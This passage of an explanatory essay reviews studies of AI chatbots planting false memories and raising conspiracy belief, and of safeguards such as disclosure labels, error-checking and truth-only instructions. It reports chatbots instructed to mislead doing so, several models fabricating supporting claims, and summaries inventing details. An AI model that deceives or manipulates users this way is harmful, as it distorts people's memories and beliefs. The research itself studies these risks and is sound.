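The experiment tested the first step and showed that a chatbot instructed to mislead can plant false memories. It is less clear whether fitting the falsehoods to the user helps. The chatbot could fit its false points to what people wrote, but no group talked with a chatbot that inserted the same points regardless of what they wrote. The closest evidence comes from the robbery study by Chan and colleagues, in which replies that confirmed and embellished each person's own mistakes led to more false memories than a fixed script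 did.

The researchers assumed, but did not test, that a chatbot could manipulate people at scale. Only 36 people used the misleading chatbot. Software can hold many conversations at once, but a manipulator would also have to get people to use the chatbot and discuss the right subject with it. In the experiment, the researchers assigned participants both the chatbot and the subject.

The argument also depends on false memories being useful to a manipulator. Pataranutaporn told Flam that someone who wants to borrow the authority of the New York Times doesn't have to fake its website, only convince people that they once read something there. The experiment supports part of this, since people attributed the chatbot's points to the article. But it did not test whether they found those points more believable as a result.

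In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus explained that one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory is to slip a falsehood into a question that seems to be about something else, as the robbery study did with the car. She added that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer, "true or false". Chatbots often give positive feedback without being instructed to deceive, so some of this risk exists even when no one is trying to manipulate the user.

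Maes has used the strongest language. She considers all of this very dangerous, according to *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), IT之家's Chinese report on her interview with the Washington Post. She was discussing the experiment with AI-edited photographs, in which people who saw the edited versions were also overconfident in their false memories (Yildirim, *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, 2026). The chatbot experiment gives less support for the concern about overconfidence, because its misled participants were less confident overall than the other groups that received a summary or a chat.

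### Errors that nobody planted

Maes also develops AI memory aids. Her group's systems, Memoro and MemPal, record parts of a person's day so they can later ask what someone said or where their keys are. A device like this could plant a false memory by getting something wrong. Pataranutaporn told The Atlantic that a model's hallucination, a false statement that it presents as fact, "continues, and can make us hallucinate as well."

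How often ordinary systems make such mistakes depends on the task. Before their memory experiment, Sim, Eiger and Kohno checked how well ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised the car-crash animations. Each model summarised the stop-sign version and the yield-sign version five times each, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

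Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and 19 left out the collision. SmarterArticles reports that 13 contained inaccuracies the researchers classed as critical and that 12 added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details.

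These figures don't measure how often AI summaries are wrong in general. The two videos were almost identical, so the 20 summaries were in effect repeated attempts at one unusual task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, and Google already had more capable ones. Some systems process a video as a series of still images, so they may miss a brief impact. A model that fails on these videos might do much better with the text of an article.

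The omissions also differ in kind from the wrong road sign in the memory experiment. Sim, Eiger and Kohno did not test whether people who have watched a car hit a pedestrian forget it because a summary leaves it out, and a collision is probably much harder to forget than a sign. People might be more likely to adopt the invented pedestrians and vehicles as memories.

### Checking an AI's account against memory

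Organisations that use AI to write records often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the software used in American policing drafts a report of what an officer did and observed, and the officer must review it. California's Senate Bill 524 requires AI-generated police reports to include a disclosure and an officer's affidavit that they have reviewed the report for accuracy, A&E reports.

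This safeguard works only if reading the draft doesn't change the officer's memory. An officer who reads that a driver passed a yield sign may start to remember a yield sign, find that the draft matches that memory, and sign the affidavit in good faith. If the misled participants in the road-sign experiment had proofread the summary from memory, more of them would have approved the error than caught it.

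It therefore matters whether officers record what they remember before they see an AI draft. Some products have them type in the facts or answer questions aloud first. The most ambitious system works from body-camera recordings without the officer's direct involvement, so the officer may read the AI's version before writing anything down. Having officers write a short account first would preserve a record that the draft could not have influenced, but the draft could still change their memories afterwards.

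### From false memories to false beliefs

A manipulator usually wants people to believe or do something, but participants in the 2025 experiment were only asked what an article contained. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first released in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

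Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The conversation opened with the participant's description of the theory, so the model could respond to that person's reasons. In three of the studies, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

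The first study used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second study used the standard GPT-4o, but its safeguards made little difference, and the model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In the third study, researchers instructed the model to use only accurate claims, and the fourth compared four newer models. The table gives the results for chatbots instructed to promote a theory.

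| Model | Change in belief (points) | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the exception because it mostly ignored its instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. The other three newer models usually complied. The amount of lying was a poor guide to how persuasive a model was, since Claude Opus 4.6 moved people at least as far as Gemini 3 Pro with less than half the share of false claims.

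True claims had no clear advantage on average, but they produced more of the largest changes. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

These studies add strong evidence that a chatbot instructed to mislead can change what people think is true, a part of the manipulation argument that the 2025 experiment left open. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. But Costello and colleagues did not test memory, so a participant could leave convinced that the government was hiding something and still remember that a chatbot had supplied the evidence.

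We therefore don't know whether false memories contribute to false beliefs. They might, if people trust a newspaper more than a chatbot and forget which one a claim came from. An experiment could test this by asking people, right after the conversation and again some weeks later, where they saw each claim and how likely it is to be true.

### Safeguards tested on memory

Labelling text as AI-made did not protect people in the road-sign experiment. Neuroscience News reports that they accepted the false sign at the same rate whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or a human transcriber. People's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. A label identifies who wrote a text but not which sentence is wrong, and someone who only vaguely remembers the sign has little else to help them spot the error.

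Looking for errors seems to help more. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The false report impaired their memory of the incident and affected how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively checking the report for errors reduced the harm, as did watching the body-camera footage.

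The researchers call these safeguards "largely effective" in the journal article, but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, calls them only "partial protection." Either way, some of the harm could remain. The participants read about the incident instead of witnessing it, so the result may not fully apply to an officer who was there.

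Another limitation of footage is that people can misremember it. In earlier work that Discover describes, Deryn Strange, a member of Spearing's team, and her colleagues found that a false police report could distort people's memories of body-camera footage they had watched. Seeing a recording once may not be enough, and people may need to go back to it when a question comes up. Dana, the imaginary participant in the 2025 experiment, could reopen the article and search for "grants" to check whether it mentioned security grants, without relying on memory.

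### Safeguards tested on belief and persuasion

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice reduces a chatbot's influence. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including its orders to persuade them and hide that goal.

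Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Of the people who had seen no label, 29.5% later falsely remembered one. People who had read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

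Requiring operators to disclose their intent is a promising rule for open political campaigns, but it depends on the operator being honest. Someone who secretly wants to plant false memories will not publish the instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also did not test memory. A warning might make people more careful about what they take from a conversation, but it could do little for someone who later forgets that the claim came from the chatbot.

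Telling a model to use only true claims addresses the problem earlier. In the study by Costello and colleagues, this instruction cut the increase in conspiracy belief by about two thirds, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not try to promote the theory. In many of these, it argued against the theory once it began to present accurate facts. In the rest of the conversations, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

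False memories could arise in the same way. The verb "smashed" in Loftus and Palmer's question made no claim about broken glass, yet people who read it were more likely to report glass. The instruction is also useless against a manipulator who writes the chatbot's instructions and can leave it out. GPT-5.2's behaviour is more encouraging because it held up against instructions to deceive. But no instruction can make a model accurate about something it has misperceived. The prompt in the crash-video audit had already asked for facts only.

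Correcting people afterwards worked surprisingly well on their beliefs. Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had probably misled them, then had another chatbot read the conversation and rebut its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than before they had heard any argument. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which false claims kept influencing people's reasoning after a correction.

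The correction also came straight after the deception, and it could address every false claim because the researchers had the full conversation. An outside fact-checker would rarely have the full text of a private chat. Successfully correcting a person's belief also doesn't necessarily correct their memory. Dana could learn that the rumour about the grants was false and still wrongly remember that the article had reported it.

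### Checking outside the laboratory

All these experiments arguably exaggerate the danger. Outside the laboratory, people can check other sources, as Hedrih notes, and they can choose their chatbots, whereas participants had to use the one they were given. A company whose product regularly planted falsehoods would risk losing its users once journalists or researchers noticed.

Some of the conspiracy results support this view. People who talked with the newer models also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 promoted a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour rose by less than nine percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant. When the four models argued against a theory, that share fell by 23.9 points. People seem to be more careful about what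 they say in public than about what they believe.

But people who can check a claim won't necessarily do so, because people check what they doubt. *First Impressions* (2026) offers some evidence that doubt about AI in general is not enough. Participants could read both AI summaries and user reviews, and mostly considered the reviews more helpful. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. They were already sceptical of the summaries, but did not notice how much the summaries had swayed them.

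Being able to choose a chatbot may not protect people much from manipulation. In the first two conspiracy studies, people rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as more informative, better argued and less adversarial than the one that challenged it. People who choose a chatbot because they enjoy talking to it could easily end up with a misleading one.

People may also leave the checking to another AI. Over a month, Rani and colleagues, including Maes, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake, with a chatbot's help in some sessions. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it. But on new items without help, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study is small, and some of the decline could be because participants tried less hard over time, but it provides no evidence that practice with a helpful chatbot prepares people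 to catch a misleading one.
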